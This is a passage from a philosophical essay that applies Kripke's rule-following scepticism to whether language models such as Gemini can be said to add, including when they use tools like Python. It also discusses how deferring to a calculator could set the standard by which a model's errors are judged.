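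A program or a call to a tool doesn't show whether the model can compute the sum itself, since people use calculators both for sums they could do by hand and for sums they couldn't. The experiment with MD5 shows how researchers can distinguish skill at arithmetic from the ability to organize a long calculation. It tested only organization when the model had exact tools, and it tested arithmetic as well when a second copy of the model replaced them.

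Whether the model can add may therefore depend on what counts as the model. The network can add 100-digit numbers with Python but may not be able to without it. This doesn't justify interpreting the network alone as meaning a function other than addition. If Gemini's program returns the right sum and Gemini then miscopies a digit, the final answer is clearly a mistake, because it differs from the result Gemini itself requested.

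Unlike Xu and colleagues' small network, a language model can check its answer against a calculator's. Researchers could show a model its wrong answer to a long sum alongside the calculator's answer and see which one it keeps. If it regularly gave up its own, it would resemble a speaker who defers to others on how to tell elms from beeches. Its wrong answers would then count as errors by a standard that it applies itself.

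Kripke's sceptic could still ask what makes it true that "+" in the model's program stands for addition, and he would treat the model's tendency to defer to a calculator as one more disposition. The designers' intentions settle what the program should do, as with any calculator, but the sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the designers meant addition by "+".
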